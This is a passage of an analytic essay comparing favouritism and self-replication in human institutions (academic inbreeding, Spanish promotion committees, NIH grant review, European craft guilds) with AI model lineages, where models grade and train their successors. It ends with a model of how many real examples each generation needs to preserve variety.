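The remaining disadvantage for women was almost the same in Italy and Spain when measured in percentage points. As a share of men's success rate, it was 4% in Italy and 12% in Spain, mainly because far fewer candidates passed in Spain. The comparison therefore gives little reason to favour the Italian rules over Spain's, where candidates gave oral presentations and the process was less transparent.

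The law firms Gorman studied also had explicit criteria, and some of them favoured men. But because the criteria were written down, an outsider could at least find the bias, which would have been harder if the partners had relied on an unspoken sense of fit.

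## Universities that hire their own graduates

Researchers call it academic inbreeding when a university employs people who earned their doctorates there. This resembles a lineage of AI models more closely than Kanter's homosocial reproduction does, because managers choose their successors but rarely educate them, whereas professors often do both. Professors train doctoral students, help decide who gets a post, and later work beside people who will train and select the next generation.

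Alipova, Litvinova and colleagues (2018), in *Inbreds and Non-Inbreds Among Russian Academics*, describe how hiring a university's own graduates could hold back new ideas. Young academics who want a career where they studied have to stay on good terms with their seniors, so they avoid scientific independence. Colleagues may also see a move elsewhere as a betrayal.

### How to count home-grown staff

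The simplest measure of self-hiring is the share of a university's staff who earned their doctorates there. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (2022) reports a share of 9.1% for American professors and cites 36% for Russia, 67% for South Africa and 73% for Portugal.

A high share of such hires doesn't prove favouritism. A university that trains a fifth of a country's physicists would fill about a fifth of its physics posts with its own graduates even if it hired at random. The American researchers therefore compared real hiring with randomly reshuffled hiring, in which every university still produced and recruited as many academics as before. In every field, universities hired their own graduates more often than in the reshuffled version, from 1.1 times as often in theatre to 29.3 times in nursing.

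Another measure compares the chances that a university's own graduates and other universities' graduates have of getting a post there. According to La Vie des idées (2026), researchers in France had no records of individual appointments, so they used a database of doctorates from 1970 to 2002. They estimated that a university's own graduates were 18 times more likely than other universities' graduates to become doctoral supervisors there. The essay calls this estimate highly imperfect, partly because years pass between an academic's appointment and the first doctorate they supervise.

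Such a ratio can be high even when a university's own graduates fill a small share of its posts. If a university hires 2 of its own 10 graduates and 11 of 1,000 outsiders, its own graduates are about 18 times as likely to be hired, but they fill only 2 of the 13 posts.

Neither measure separates people who never left their university from those who worked elsewhere and came back, whom researchers call "silver-corded". Alipova and colleagues made this distinction in Russia, and it changes which group looks more inbred.

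| | Own graduate, first job there | Own graduate, first job elsewhere | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| University teachers in nine regions | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Leading mathematicians | 23% | 34% | 43% |

The mathematicians are more inbred than the teachers if inbreeding means working at the university that granted your doctorate (57% against 44%), but less inbred if you must also have started your career there (23% against 38%).

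### Do home-grown academics publish less?

Most research on academic inbreeding counts publications. *Navel Gazing* (Horta, Veloso and Grediaga, 2010) found that academics in Mexico who worked at the university that trained them published less than their colleagues. Science 2.0's *Academic inbreeding alert* reports that they produced 15% fewer peer-reviewed publications on average, except in education and the humanities, and that the data came from 14 institutions between 1999 and 2002.

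The home-grown staff also focused more on their own institution and were less open to the rest of the scientific world. Horta, Veloso and Grediaga consider this a critical reason for the lower output. But these staff did more than their share of the teaching and outreach, which left their colleagues more time for research. The researchers conclude that a limited number of home-grown staff can help a university, but that when they dominate a department, they hold back everyone in it, including people hired from outside.

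Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose outsiders publish two papers a year and home-grown staff publish 15% fewer, or 1.7. If two members of a ten-person department are home-grown, the other eight can make up the loss by publishing 4% more. If eight are home-grown, the other two would have to publish 60% more.

The largest study, *The Academic Inbreeding Controversy* (2022), found the opposite among more than 79,000 researchers in Brazil, across all fields. Those hired by the university they graduated from published significantly more than the others in every category except books. The most productive of these hires had spent time at another institution, either during their doctorate or as a visiting scholar.

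Results from other countries are just as mixed. Alipova and colleagues report that Horta (2013) found that academics in Portugal who had never left their university published 20% fewer articles in international journals than outsiders, although their internal output was higher. Morichika and Shibayama (2015), in *Impact of inbreeding on scientific productivity*, studied a single Japanese university department and found signs of lower productivity among people who had trained there. They attributed this partly to hiring on grounds other than merit. Laboratories with a larger share of their own graduates also produced less.

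*The effect of academic inbreeding on scientific effectiveness* (Inanc and Tuncer, 2011) reports the most extreme estimate, that inbred academics had an h-index about 89% lower than others after controls. A researcher with an h-index of 12 has 12 papers with at least 12 citations each. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the other studies, and differences in who stays at their university could explain much of it.

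### Why the results conflict

Nobody assigns graduates at random to stay or leave, so these comparisons mix the effect of staying with differences between the people who stay and those who go. A university might keep its best students, or give posts to weaker ones out of loyalty. Suppose the graduates it keeps would have published 15% more than outsiders wherever they worked, and staying reduces their output by 10%. They would still publish 3.5% more than outsiders, and a researcher might conclude that staying does no harm.

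*Academic inbreeding and productivity of STEM early career researchers in different environments* (Slepykh, 2025) compared 1,132 early-career researchers in Russia. At prestigious institutions, and in regions with a small or moderate number of academic employers, researchers who stayed at the university that trained them published as much as those who had moved. They published less than those who had moved at universities without special status and in metropolitan regions.

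Selection could produce this pattern. Where there are few other employers, even excellent graduates may stay because they have nowhere else to go. In a large city, the strongest can move to a better institution nearby, so those who stay may be weaker on average. Slepykh also suggests that the good training graduates receive at a prestigious institution may offset the disadvantages of staying.

Studies also disagree about whom to count. In older American research that Alipova and colleagues review, Dutton found that academics who had never left their university did worse, but those who had left and returned did not. Researchers who combine the two groups could therefore find a weaker effect, or none. Hargens and Farr found lower output among both groups in American science and mathematics, but not in the leading departments.

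Which output is measured may matter most. Sivak and Yudkevich found that Russian economists employed by the university that trained them published about as much as others, but more of it in their own university's journals and less in national ones. If local colleagues run those journals, a count of publications partly measures the approval of people with the same training.

Alipova and colleagues compared staff who had graduated from their own university with outsiders, using several measures in three Russian datasets. They found no clear difference in recent output. But among 279 leading mathematicians, the outsiders had a career h-index 53% higher after adjusting for age, and 42% more citations per paper. The two groups had similar numbers of papers in Web of Science, an international research index.

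The disadvantages of staying may build up over a career, or mobile mathematicians may have moved to better universities with higher standards. The sample was also unusual because it contained only mathematicians whom highly cited colleagues had recommended as experts. Unlike in Brazil, returners in this group did not clearly outperform people who had stayed.

In a letter replying to Slepykh, Pacheco-Torgal (2026) similarly argues that counting publications misses the quality of research. His example is Portugal, where inbreeding is close to 70% and output is high, but international distinction is comparatively modest. One country is not enough to show that inbreeding caused this, but the example does show why a university that publishes a lot might still have a problem.

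### Narrower research topics

A narrower range of research topics is closer to a blind spot than low output is. Academics can see low output in their lists of publications, but a department may not notice that it has stopped asking certain questions, because its members no longer think of them. This narrowing resembles the way models trained on model-written text lose rare cases.

Horta, Meoli and Santos (2022), in *Academic inbreeding and choice of strategic research approaches*, examined the research plans of more than 7,000 academics in over 140 countries. Home-grown academics were less ambitious, innovative and willing to take risks than mobile ones, and they worked less across disciplines. According to Times Higher Education, their plans focused 19.6% less on discovery, and they were 6 percentage points less inclined towards "trailblazing" research. That gap was only slightly smaller,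 at 4.5 points, for academics who had left and later returned.

Earlier writers had expected doctoral mentors to influence the plans of home-grown academics more than those of other academics. Horta and colleagues also tested this and found no sign of it. The narrowing may therefore come from the institution as a whole, or from cautious people choosing to stay, rather than from students copying their teachers. In Japan, Morichika and Shibayama found that home-grown academics changed subject less often during their careers. These academics may have been avoiding risk, as the researchers suggest, or they may have specialised.

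People at universities that hire their own graduates may not see the practice as a fault. In *Academic inbreeding*, Altbach, Yudkevich and Rumbley analysed eight countries where it is widespread. They concluded that it harms universities, but that academics in those countries widely see it as normal.

None of these researchers measured whether topics narrow further with each academic generation. That would require comparing home-grown academics whose supervisors were also home-grown with those whose supervisors came from elsewhere. The findings on whole departments and laboratories are a reason to make that comparison, since inward-looking staff may also prefer inward-looking recruits. But hiring home-grown academics does not always perpetuate itself. According to Times Higher Education, Horta and colleagues write that the practice has mostly subsided in developed systems such as those of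 Britain and the United States. Horta told the magazine that it may help young university systems while they are starting doctoral programmes, but causes trouble later.

### Spanish professors who judged their own students

A professor who prefers a former student may be biased, or may know from years of working together that the student is good. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how the chosen candidates perform later, and the evaluators must be randomly assigned to candidates.

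In the 1990s, Spanish universities gave 93% of tenured posts to internal candidates, about 70% of whom had also earned their doctorate at the same university. To make promotion depend more on merit, the government introduced national exams in 2002, with randomly chosen committees. Bagues and colleagues used this random selection to study gender, and *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) used it to study connections. Zinovyeva and Bagues's 2012 working paper describes 967 exams and nearly 32,000 applications.

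Evaluators were supposed to withdraw if they were very close to a candidate, but only 22 withdrew of the 832 professors whom the lottery assigned to judge their own doctoral students.

Candidates for full professorships who had their adviser or a co-author on the committee succeeded three times as often as candidates with no connection. However, good researchers also tend to know more professors. Zinovyeva and Bagues therefore compared each candidate's connections on the committee with the number that chance would produce:

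chance of promotion = average chance + β × (connections drawn − connections expected)

A candidate who knows 10 of 100 eligible professors can expect 0.7 of them on a committee of seven. If the lottery picks two of them, the candidate has 1.3 more connections than expected. Because this surplus is random, β measures how much a connection itself adds to the candidate's chance of promotion. The average chance of promotion was about 11%.

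| Evaluator's connection to the candidate | Effect on chance of promotion | Relative increase | Promoted candidates' research over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral adviser or co-author | +9 points | 78% | Weaker than other promoted candidates' |
| Colleague at the same university | +4 points | 35% | Weaker |
| Slight acquaintance, such as an examiner of the candidate's thesis | +2 points | 19% | Stronger |

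For comparison, a candidate one standard deviation above average on each of four measures (publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees) gained about 7 points, slightly less than a candidate gained from having an adviser on the committee.

The last column helps to separate bias from information. Candidates helped by their advisers had weaker research records than the others both before and after promotion. If the advisers had simply recognised hidden talent, these candidates should have caught up with or overtaken the others after promotion. Candidates with a slight acquaintance on the committee did better later, especially new associate professors, whose ability is harder to judge from a short record. This advantage was only marginally significant across all exams.

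Advisers may have valued something that publications don't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues. But Spanish evaluators said in a survey that journal publications mattered most, so Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that such qualities could explain so large an effect. They conclude that when the evaluator was an adviser, co-author or colleague, bias outweighed the benefit of knowing the candidate better, while weaker connections may have improved the choice. Evaluators with strong research records favoured their connections about as much as those with weak records.

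In *Preference Leakage*, AI judges favoured models trained on the judges' own answers. The closest human counterpart is an adviser judging a former student. The AI experiment could not show whether the judges' preferences were justified. The Spanish data include candidates' later work, which can help show whether the advisers' preferences were.

### How favouritism could reinforce itself

The Spanish system also had a possible feedback loop. Candidates from larger departments could expect 0.65 colleagues on their committee, about eight times as many as candidates from smaller ones. Each colleague helped candidates from smaller departments by 7 points and those from larger ones by about 3.5. Multiplying the expected number of colleagues by the gain from each still gives candidates from larger departments the bigger average gain, about 2.3 points compared with 0.6.

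Newly promoted professors who met the research standard could then join the pool of evaluators. The lottery kept departments from choosing their own judges, but a large department had more names in it, and more promotions would add to them and so put more of the department's colleagues on later committees. This could push a above 1 in the earlier equation. Zinovyeva and Bagues did not follow departments long enough to test whether this happened, and Spain replaced the system in 2006.

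### American reviewers who knew the applicant's field

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed their bias in judging grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Her 2013 draft covers almost 100,000 applications. She treated a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. That connection is much looser than the one between an adviser and a student.

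Knowledge and favouritism should affect reviewers' decisions differently. Suppose unconnected reviewers fund 25% of strong applications and 15% of weak ones. Connected reviewers who differed only in knowing more might fund 30% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones, because they can also see what is wrong with a weak application. If they differed only in favouring applicants they were connected to, they might fund 30% and 20%.

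To measure this, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply for these grants when the research is nearly finished, and publish it even if they get no money. So Li matched application titles to papers the same applicants published soon afterwards, and measured quality by the papers' citations.

She also had to allow for good scientists being cited by more reviewers. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. For example, one applicant might be cited by two permanent members, and another by one permanent and one temporary member. Li shows in the article's online appendix that such applicants had work of similar quality.

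Each additional connected permanent member increased an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers were biased towards their own area, but they also judged it more accurately. In the draft, the correlation between scores and outcomes was more than 50% higher for applicants connected to at least one permanent member. Li estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%. The published article describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak.

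But citations are not a fully independent measure of quality. If a whole field overvalues one kind of research, its reviewers will fund that research and its authors will cite it, so the reviewers will appear well informed. The Spanish study has the same weakness because it also relied on publications and citations. These studies can detect favouritism towards particular people or specialities, but not a preference that everyone in the field shares.

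Knowing a subject well can also make a reviewer stricter. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. Experts may notice more flaws, or they may see the applicant as a rival.

The Spanish and American results are compatible if the effect of a connection depends on how close it is. A reviewer who has read and cited someone's work has useful information about it and little personal stake, and the same may have been true of thesis committee members in Spain. Advisers know more about their students but also have more reason to want them to succeed. Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest that there may be an "optimal distance" between evaluator and candidate, which would vary between institutions.

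Excluding connected reviewers could therefore make decisions worse, but Li acknowledges that their bias can do harm. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she said that a field that looks like an old boys' club may deter minority students and students from rural institutions from entering it. Her estimate of 2 to 3% leaves out this harm, because people who never become scientists don't submit applications.

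## Guilds that trained and admitted their own successors

A craft guild was an association of the master craftsmen in one trade, usually in one town. European guilds existed from the Middle Ages into the nineteenth century, and governments gave them the exclusive right to practise their trades. In a typical guild, a boy spent several years as an apprentice, working for a master who taught him. He then worked for wages as a journeyman. If the guild admitted him as a master, he could open a workshop and take his own apprentices.

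Like guild masters, professors train their successors and help select them, but guild masters also set the standard that finished goods had to meet. An AI model can have all three powers if it writes examples for its successor, grades the successor's answers and filters the text the successor learns from.

*Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) describes a guild that used its control of the test against an outsider. In 1757 Franz Strickner, a journeyman stonemason from a small town near Vienna, had taken over a Viennese master's workshop and wanted to become a master himself. The guild preferred a local master's son and refused to examine Strickner's masterpiece, the piece of work with which a candidate proved his skill. The records don't show which of them won.

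*Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, by the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, describes a similar conflict over quality. In 1661 the weaver Jacob Zeyher complained that his guild in Wildberg, a small town in south-west Germany, would not put its seal on his cloth. He could not sell it without the seal, although customers in another town wanted cloth of that width. The guild called his cloths "absolutely terrible" and very cheap. Ogilvie points out that nobody can now tell whether the cloth was bad or only non-standard, since the guild had a reason to condemn it either way.

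### Did guild training pass on skill?

Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that the main purpose of guilds was to make training possible, whereas historians had long regarded them as cartels that kept competitors out. A master bore the cost of teaching in the early years and recovered it later, when the apprentice was skilled but still worked for low pay. If the apprentice left early or a rival hired him away, the master lost his investment. Masters could also cheat, by using apprentices as cheap labour and dismissing them before they had learned the trade. Guilds punished both kinds of cheating, and they found a new master for an apprentice whose first one died.

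Epstein also argued that guilds charged masters' relatives low entry fees or none because the fee was a deposit against misconduct, and guilds needed a smaller deposit from people they already knew. He doubted that guilds could keep many people out. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

Ogilvie replied that many trades did not need guild training. In 1582, weavers of heavy woollen cloth in Württemberg, the territory around Wildberg, complained about peasants, other craftsmen and some women who were making worsted, a lighter cloth. These people had learned for only a few weeks or months and were selling their cloth successfully abroad. The worsted weavers' own guild later required six years of apprenticeship and work as a journeyman, yet a fifth of the widows who ran workshops had been married to a master for less than six years.

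According to Ogilvie, Epstein answered in 2008 that the complaint of 1582 showed how poor work could damage a craft's reputation, and that the women had been trained, though informally. Ogilvie replied that worsted weaving was too new in Württemberg to have a reputation, and that informal training supported her argument because it worked without a guild. Her evidence is strong for worsted, but she accepts that some other crafts may have needed long training.

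Ogilvie also argues that guilds were poor examiners. They often certified apprentices without testing them, and as associations of masters they had an incentive to approve members' sons whatever their ability. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, she concedes that guild apprenticeships probably brought some benefits, but adds that between a third and a half of apprentices dropped out.

Dropping out did not always mean the training had failed. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, cite research finding that many London apprentices left by mutual consent. By one calculation, 22% of those who did not finish had moved to another master.

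### Did guilds resist new techniques?

Guild inspectors could examine only the finished product, so a craftsman could change how he worked without their noticing. Epstein thought this was one reason guilds were less hostile to innovation than their rules suggest. Inspections were also rare. In the seventeenth century, when London was approaching half a million inhabitants, its coopers' guild visited no more than 30 workshops every three months.

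He also thought historians had misread some famous refusals to adopt new machines. In the late thirteenth century, makers of high-quality cloth rejected the fulling mill, a machine for thickening woollen cloth, because early mills damaged fine fabrics. Their opposition faded once the machine improved. Masters in the same guild also sometimes wanted different things. When looms up to eight times as productive reached seventeenth-century London, wealthy silk merchants and master weavers introduced them despite fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen.

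Ogilvie argues that guilds weakened the incentive to innovate even when they did not ban anything. Every master shared in the monopoly whether or not he invented something, and competitors could not force him to improve. Guild meetings spread information, but when members discussed a new technique, they more often planned to oppose it than to adopt it.

Epstein took the guilds' survival for more than 500 years as a sign that they were useful. In *Rehabilitating the guilds*, Ogilvie (2008) replied that an institution can last because it enriches powerful people, even if it harms the economy as a whole.

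Comparisons between places support Ogilvie's view, though they cannot isolate the effect of guilds. England, Holland and Flanders had the weakest guilds and the fastest growth, but they also differed from Germany and Spain in their governments, taxes and wars. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie, 2020) draws a closer comparison from Stasavage's work on 85 cities between 1000 and 1800. Population grew more slowly in cities where guilds had revolted and won seats on the town council. Failed revolts had no such effect, so unrest alone does not explain the difference.

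### Who became a master

If guilds mainly protected their members' families, most new masters would be masters' sons. Prak and colleagues tested this with records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 European towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21, mostly from 1600 to 1800. They counted how many new masters were children of members and how many came from the town itself.

Masters' children averaged 26% of new masters in French guilds, 27% in the Low Countries and 44% in Germany. In England the share rarely exceeded 20%. Only one guild in seven recruited half or more of its new masters from members' children, and in about six guilds out of ten most new masters came from outside the town. The shares varied widely between towns and trades.

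| Guild | Period | Members' children among new masters | Locals among new masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butchers, 's-Hertogenbosch | 1749–75 | 100% | – |
| Coopers, 's-Hertogenbosch | 1749–75 | 9% | – |
| Worsted weavers, Wildberg | 1700–60 | 91% | – |
| Seamstresses, Paris | 1735–76 | 8% | – |
| Tailors, Turin | 1705 | 5% | – |
| Clothworkers, London | 1600–49 | 9% | 18% |
| Clothworkers, London | 1750–99 | 24% | 61% |
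| Various guilds, Madrid | 1750–99 | 16% | 29% |
| Shoemakers, Vienna | 1742 | – | 15% |
| Goldsmiths, Vienna | 1742 | – | 48% |
| Sword-cutlers, Vienna | 1742 | – | 70% |

The butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch, in the Netherlands, privately owned a fixed number of stalls in the town's meat hall. They admitted only members' sons and sons-in-law. Some were admitted as toddlers, so they almost certainly had not passed a test of skill.

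Town size predicted openness better than region or the guilds' political power did. In a town ten times larger, the share of masters' children tended to be about 15 percentage points lower. Prak and colleagues suggest that guilds let outsiders in because towns needed immigrants to keep up their populations, and because a craftsman rejected by a guild could set up in the suburbs, where the guild had little control.

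They also point out that sons often follow their fathers into a trade even without a guild. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60% of textile workers had entered their father's trade. A high share of masters' sons among new masters is therefore weak evidence that a guild kept outsiders out. A low share can also be misleading, because it doesn't count men who married into masters' families. In four guilds in the German town of Hildesheim, about 60% of new masters had married a master's daughter or widow.

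In Ogilvie's larger sample of 499 guilds between 1375 and 1860, a somewhat higher share of members, 37%, were sons of existing members. Both sides therefore find that most masters were not masters' sons. They disagree about what this means, because Prak and colleagues count the people who got in, while Ogilvie also considers those who did not. Almost no guilds admitted women as masters. About 90% of Europeans lived outside towns, where guilds were rare. The average entry fee was 276 days of a labourer's wages, and masters' sons paid less than half as much as other local applicants. Across 47 towns, guild masters headed only 36% of households.

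Evidence that most new masters were outsiders is compatible with evidence that masters' sons had a better chance of entry. Suppose a guild admits all 30 masters' sons who apply and 70 of the 700 outsiders. Outsiders make up 70% of the new masters, but a son who applies is ten times as likely to be admitted as an outsider.

### Did guilds become more closed over time?

In Wildberg, masters' sons made up 60% of new worsted weavers between 1598 and 1647. The share rose to 91% in the late seventeenth century and stayed there between 1700 and 1760. Ogilvie attributes the rise to the guild, which set higher requirements for outsiders, complained that the craft was "overfilled", and had many members with more than one son who wanted to join. By her account, Epstein thought that outsiders had stopped wanting to set up business there. The guild's complaints about outsiders count against his explanation.

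In Wildberg, insiders seem to have used their control of entry to admit still more insiders. But it was one small town, and Prak and colleagues found no such general trend. The average share of masters' children stayed between 21 and 30% in each of the four half-centuries from 1600 to 1800.

In London, locals rose from 28% of new masters in the early seventeenth century to 37% in the second half of the century. The share of locals among the city's women also rose, from 23% to 31%, and guild entry rules for men could not have caused that increase. The rise among new masters therefore probably reflected a change in the city's population.

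### Learning from more than one master

Entry figures don't measure whether a guild's techniques improved. De la Croix and colleagues built a mathematical model of how craftsmen pass knowledge to the next generation. Its central idea is that an apprentice can learn from several masters and keep the best technique he sees.

Suppose there are three ways to make a barrel, taking 6, 8 and 10 hours, and a third of masters use each. An apprentice with one master will take 8 hours on average. If he learns from three masters chosen at random and adopts the fastest method they teach him, he has a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of learning the 6-hour method, and his average time falls to 6.7 hours. If the three masters are brothers who learned from their father, they all use the same method, and the apprentice gains nothing from the second and third.

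| Generation | Unrelated masters: share using the fastest method | Unrelated masters: average hours | Masters with the same teacher: share using the fastest method | Masters with the same teacher: average hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 8.0 | 33% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 6.7 | 33% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 97% | 6.1 | 33% | 8.0 |

With unrelated masters, progress almost stops after two generations, because nearly everyone now uses the same method. Further improvement needs a new idea.

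In the full model, each craftsman has a cost h, and a lower cost means a better technique. Costs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/k, where k stands for the state of knowledge. An apprentice who learns from m masters starts with

cost learned = the lowest of h₁, h₂, …, hₘ

He then has one idea of his own. The average cost of such ideas is 1/(νk), where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how good new ideas are compared with existing techniques. He keeps whichever is cheaper, the learned technique or his own. The lowest of several independent exponential costs is also exponentially distributed, with a rate equal to the sum of their separate rates. If the masters are unrelated, knowledge in the next generation is therefore

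k(next) = (m + ν) × k

With three masters and no new ideas, k triples, so the average cost falls to a third.

### Family, clan, guild and market

Teaching takes effort, so a master might accept an apprentice's labour without teaching him anything. In de la Croix and colleagues' model, parents send a son to a master only if someone can punish a master who cheats. The paper compares four arrangements that differ in who punishes the master.

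In the family arrangement, nobody can enforce a promise between families, so boys learn only from their fathers. With one teacher per boy (m = 1), knowledge grows by a factor of 1 + ν per generation, and all of that growth comes from new ideas.

In a clan, relatives punish cheating, so a boy can also learn from uncles and cousins. But they all learned from the same elders and differ only in the ideas they have had since. The growth factor g is then

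g = 1 + ν × m / (g − ν)

Without new ideas (ν = 0), the growth factor g is 1, and knowledge does not grow no matter how many masters the clan has. For the same reason, a second AI evaluator adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

A guild punishes any member who cheats, regardless of his family, so apprentices can learn from masters they aren't related to. But it limits the number of apprentices to keep prices high. In a market, courts enforce apprenticeship contracts and the state prevents masters from colluding, so apprentices can learn from slightly more masters than under a guild.

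The table shows the results when de la Croix and colleagues put numbers into the model. A generation is 25 years.

| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

An average of 1.06 masters per apprentice means that about six in a hundred apprentices had a second master. The guild and the clan have the same number of masters per apprentice, but productivity grows seven times as fast in the guild, entirely because its masters know different things.

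Guilds speed up growth where the alternative is the clan and slow it where courts are strong enough to replace them, so Epstein and Ogilvie could each find support in this account. De la Croix and colleagues think the second situation fits the Netherlands and Britain after 1600.

### Journeymen who travelled

Few apprentices served two full apprenticeships, so the second master in the model mostly stands for briefer contacts. In Central Europe, many journeymen spent years travelling from town to town before they could become masters. Guilds ran hostels for them. A travelling journeyman saw how other workshops did the job, and the apprentices he met there could learn from him what his own master had taught him.

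De la Croix and colleagues, drawing on Epstein's later work, describe journeymen as important in spreading the best techniques. Some towns evidently agreed, because they tried to stop that spread. Nuremberg's metalworkers and Venice's glassmakers had to swear not to practise their trade elsewhere, but these bans did not work.

Ogilvie accepts that journeymen probably spread some techniques but doubts that guilds deserve much credit. Europe had about 300,000 migrant workers around 1750, and only a minority were guild journeymen. New techniques spread quickly in Renaissance Italy, Holland and eighteenth-century England, although guilds in these places did not require journeymen to travel. Technology stagnated in Germany and Austria, where guilds did require it. Many journeymen spent long periods looking for work while their skills declined, and those who wanted to settle in a new town faced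 discrimination from its guild.

Her comparison is good evidence that compulsory travel was neither necessary nor enough for technical progress. It does not show that German crafts would have done as well without the travel, since strong guilds may have blocked techniques the journeymen brought.

### What is measured and what is assumed

The growth rates come from a calibrated model, not from observation. De la Croix and colleagues based the spread of skill among craftsmen on modern US earnings and chose ν to match population growth before the year 1000. They had no direct count of masters per apprentice.

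By one set of historians' estimates, productivity in Western Europe grew about 2.5 percentage points faster per generation than in China between 1000 and 1820. Another set gives a gap of 4.8 points up to 1500 and 7.4 points afterward. De la Croix and colleagues assumed that Europe changed from families to guilds in 1250 while China kept its clans, then adjusted the cost of training until their model reproduced each gap. This required between 1.07 and 1.29 masters per apprentice. Such low numbers show that the mechanism could be strong enough to matter, but a model adjusted to fit the gap cannot prove what caused it.

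European records support one part of the account. In seventeenth-century London, relatives trained only 7 to 28% of apprentices. There is much less evidence about China, and Ogilvie disputes the contrast with Europe. A survey of 42 guilds in Peking in the 1920s found that only the porters' guild restricted entry to members' sons and brothers, while the chimney-sweeps' guild in Vienna admitted members of just 14 families for two centuries. Spain had both strong guilds and strong extended families, so guilds did not simply replace clans.

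The model also assumes that somebody always knows a better technique, so choosing among masters can produce growth indefinitely. This assumption matters for comparisons with AI. In the barrel example, however, the gains were almost exhausted after two generations.

In the model, apprentices also always recognise the best technique they have seen. Suppose instead that the coopers' guild mistakenly prizes the slowest method, which takes 10 hours, and apprentices adopt its view. With three unrelated masters, 70% of apprentices would take up that method within one generation, and the average time would rise from 8 hours to 9.3, whereas the average would stay at 8 with three masters from the same family.

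## Do outsiders break the chain, among people and among models?

An unrelated master could improve an apprentice's work only if he knew a better method and the apprentice recognised that it was better. Outside correction of AI models depends on the same two conditions. Some people expect evaluators' errors to compound, while others expect them to stay bounded. Both groups agree that correction has to come from outside the lineage, but they disagree about whether enough of it arrives.

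### Human institutions and AI training compared

| | Managers | Universities | Guilds | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Managers, alone or in panels | Professors, sometimes on national committees | Masters | Models grade and filter; people decide what to release |
| Who teaches | Mostly schools and universities | Professors | Masters | Human text and earlier models |
| How outsiders enter | Open applications, targeted recruitment | Hiring from other universities | Migration, travelling journeymen | Human data, other companies' models |
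| Independent tests of results | Few in senior jobs | Publications and citations, judged within the same field | Customers | Programs in mathematics and coding; few elsewhere |
| What the evaluator gains | Colleagues who are easy to trust | Allies and loyal former students | Less competition, places for relatives | Nothing known |

Customers provided a check on guilds that many AI evaluators lack. A buyer could refuse a leaky barrel whatever the guild thought of it. But if an AI evaluator wrongly penalises a kind of answer during training, users may never see such answers and so cannot complain that they are missing.

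Self-interest is another difference between human and AI judges. Institutions can limit its effect on people by excluding judges with a stake in the outcome or holding them to account, but an AI evaluator has little self-interest for these remedies to address. In the experiments on preference leakage, AI judges favoured models trained on the judges' own answers, even though they could not recognise those models' work. To remove that kind of favouritism, developers have to change the evaluator or its data.

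The comparison also fails because developers can copy, rerun and restart models. Copying makes errors more uniform, because one evaluator can grade every answer in a training run, whereas even like-minded managers sometimes disagree. Rerunning makes errors easier to find, since developers can train the same model with and without a suspect evaluator and compare the results. A university can't repeat its hiring in this way. Restarting from a base model can remove a trait that has built up in the parameters, but not one that has entered the training data. We can study human institutions to learn how favouritism might spread or stop, but we can't use them to set the value of a for models.

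### How many real examples a lineage needs

Fresh human data is the most direct outside correction. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that preserving variety depends on the number of real examples that reach each generation. Their share of the training set, which developers usually ask about, hardly matters for this purpose.

Gilestro, a life scientist at Imperial College London, borrowed the mathematics that biologists use for small populations, which lose rare gene variants by chance unless migrants bring them back. In his model, knowledge consists of items, such as facts or skills, that occur with different frequencies. Each new model learns from n examples of its predecessor's output and m verified real examples, and copies the frequencies it finds there. Variety is the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. After many generations, the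 share of the original variety that remains is

m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

If n is much larger than m, this is close to 2m / (2m + 1), which does not depend on n.

We can see why by tracing two examples from a training set back through the generations. At each step, the chance that both were copied from the same earlier example is about 1/n, and the chance that at least one was a fresh real example is about 2m/n. With 10 real examples and 200 model-written ones, these chances are 1 in 200 and 20 in 200. With the same 10 real examples and two million model-written ones, they are 1 in two million and 20 in two million. In both cases, a real example is 20 times as likely to turn up first, so the two examples have separate origins 20 times out of 21, and the lineage keeps 95% of the variety. A larger training set loses variety more slowly, so the same few real examples can replace what it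 loses.

Keeping a particular rare item takes far more data. If an item makes up a share p of real data, the chance that it appears among m real examples is 1 − e^(−mp). The table shows this chance for an item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples, assuming a much larger training set.

| Real examples per generation | Overall variety kept | Chance that the rare item is among them |
|---|---|---|
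| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 95% |

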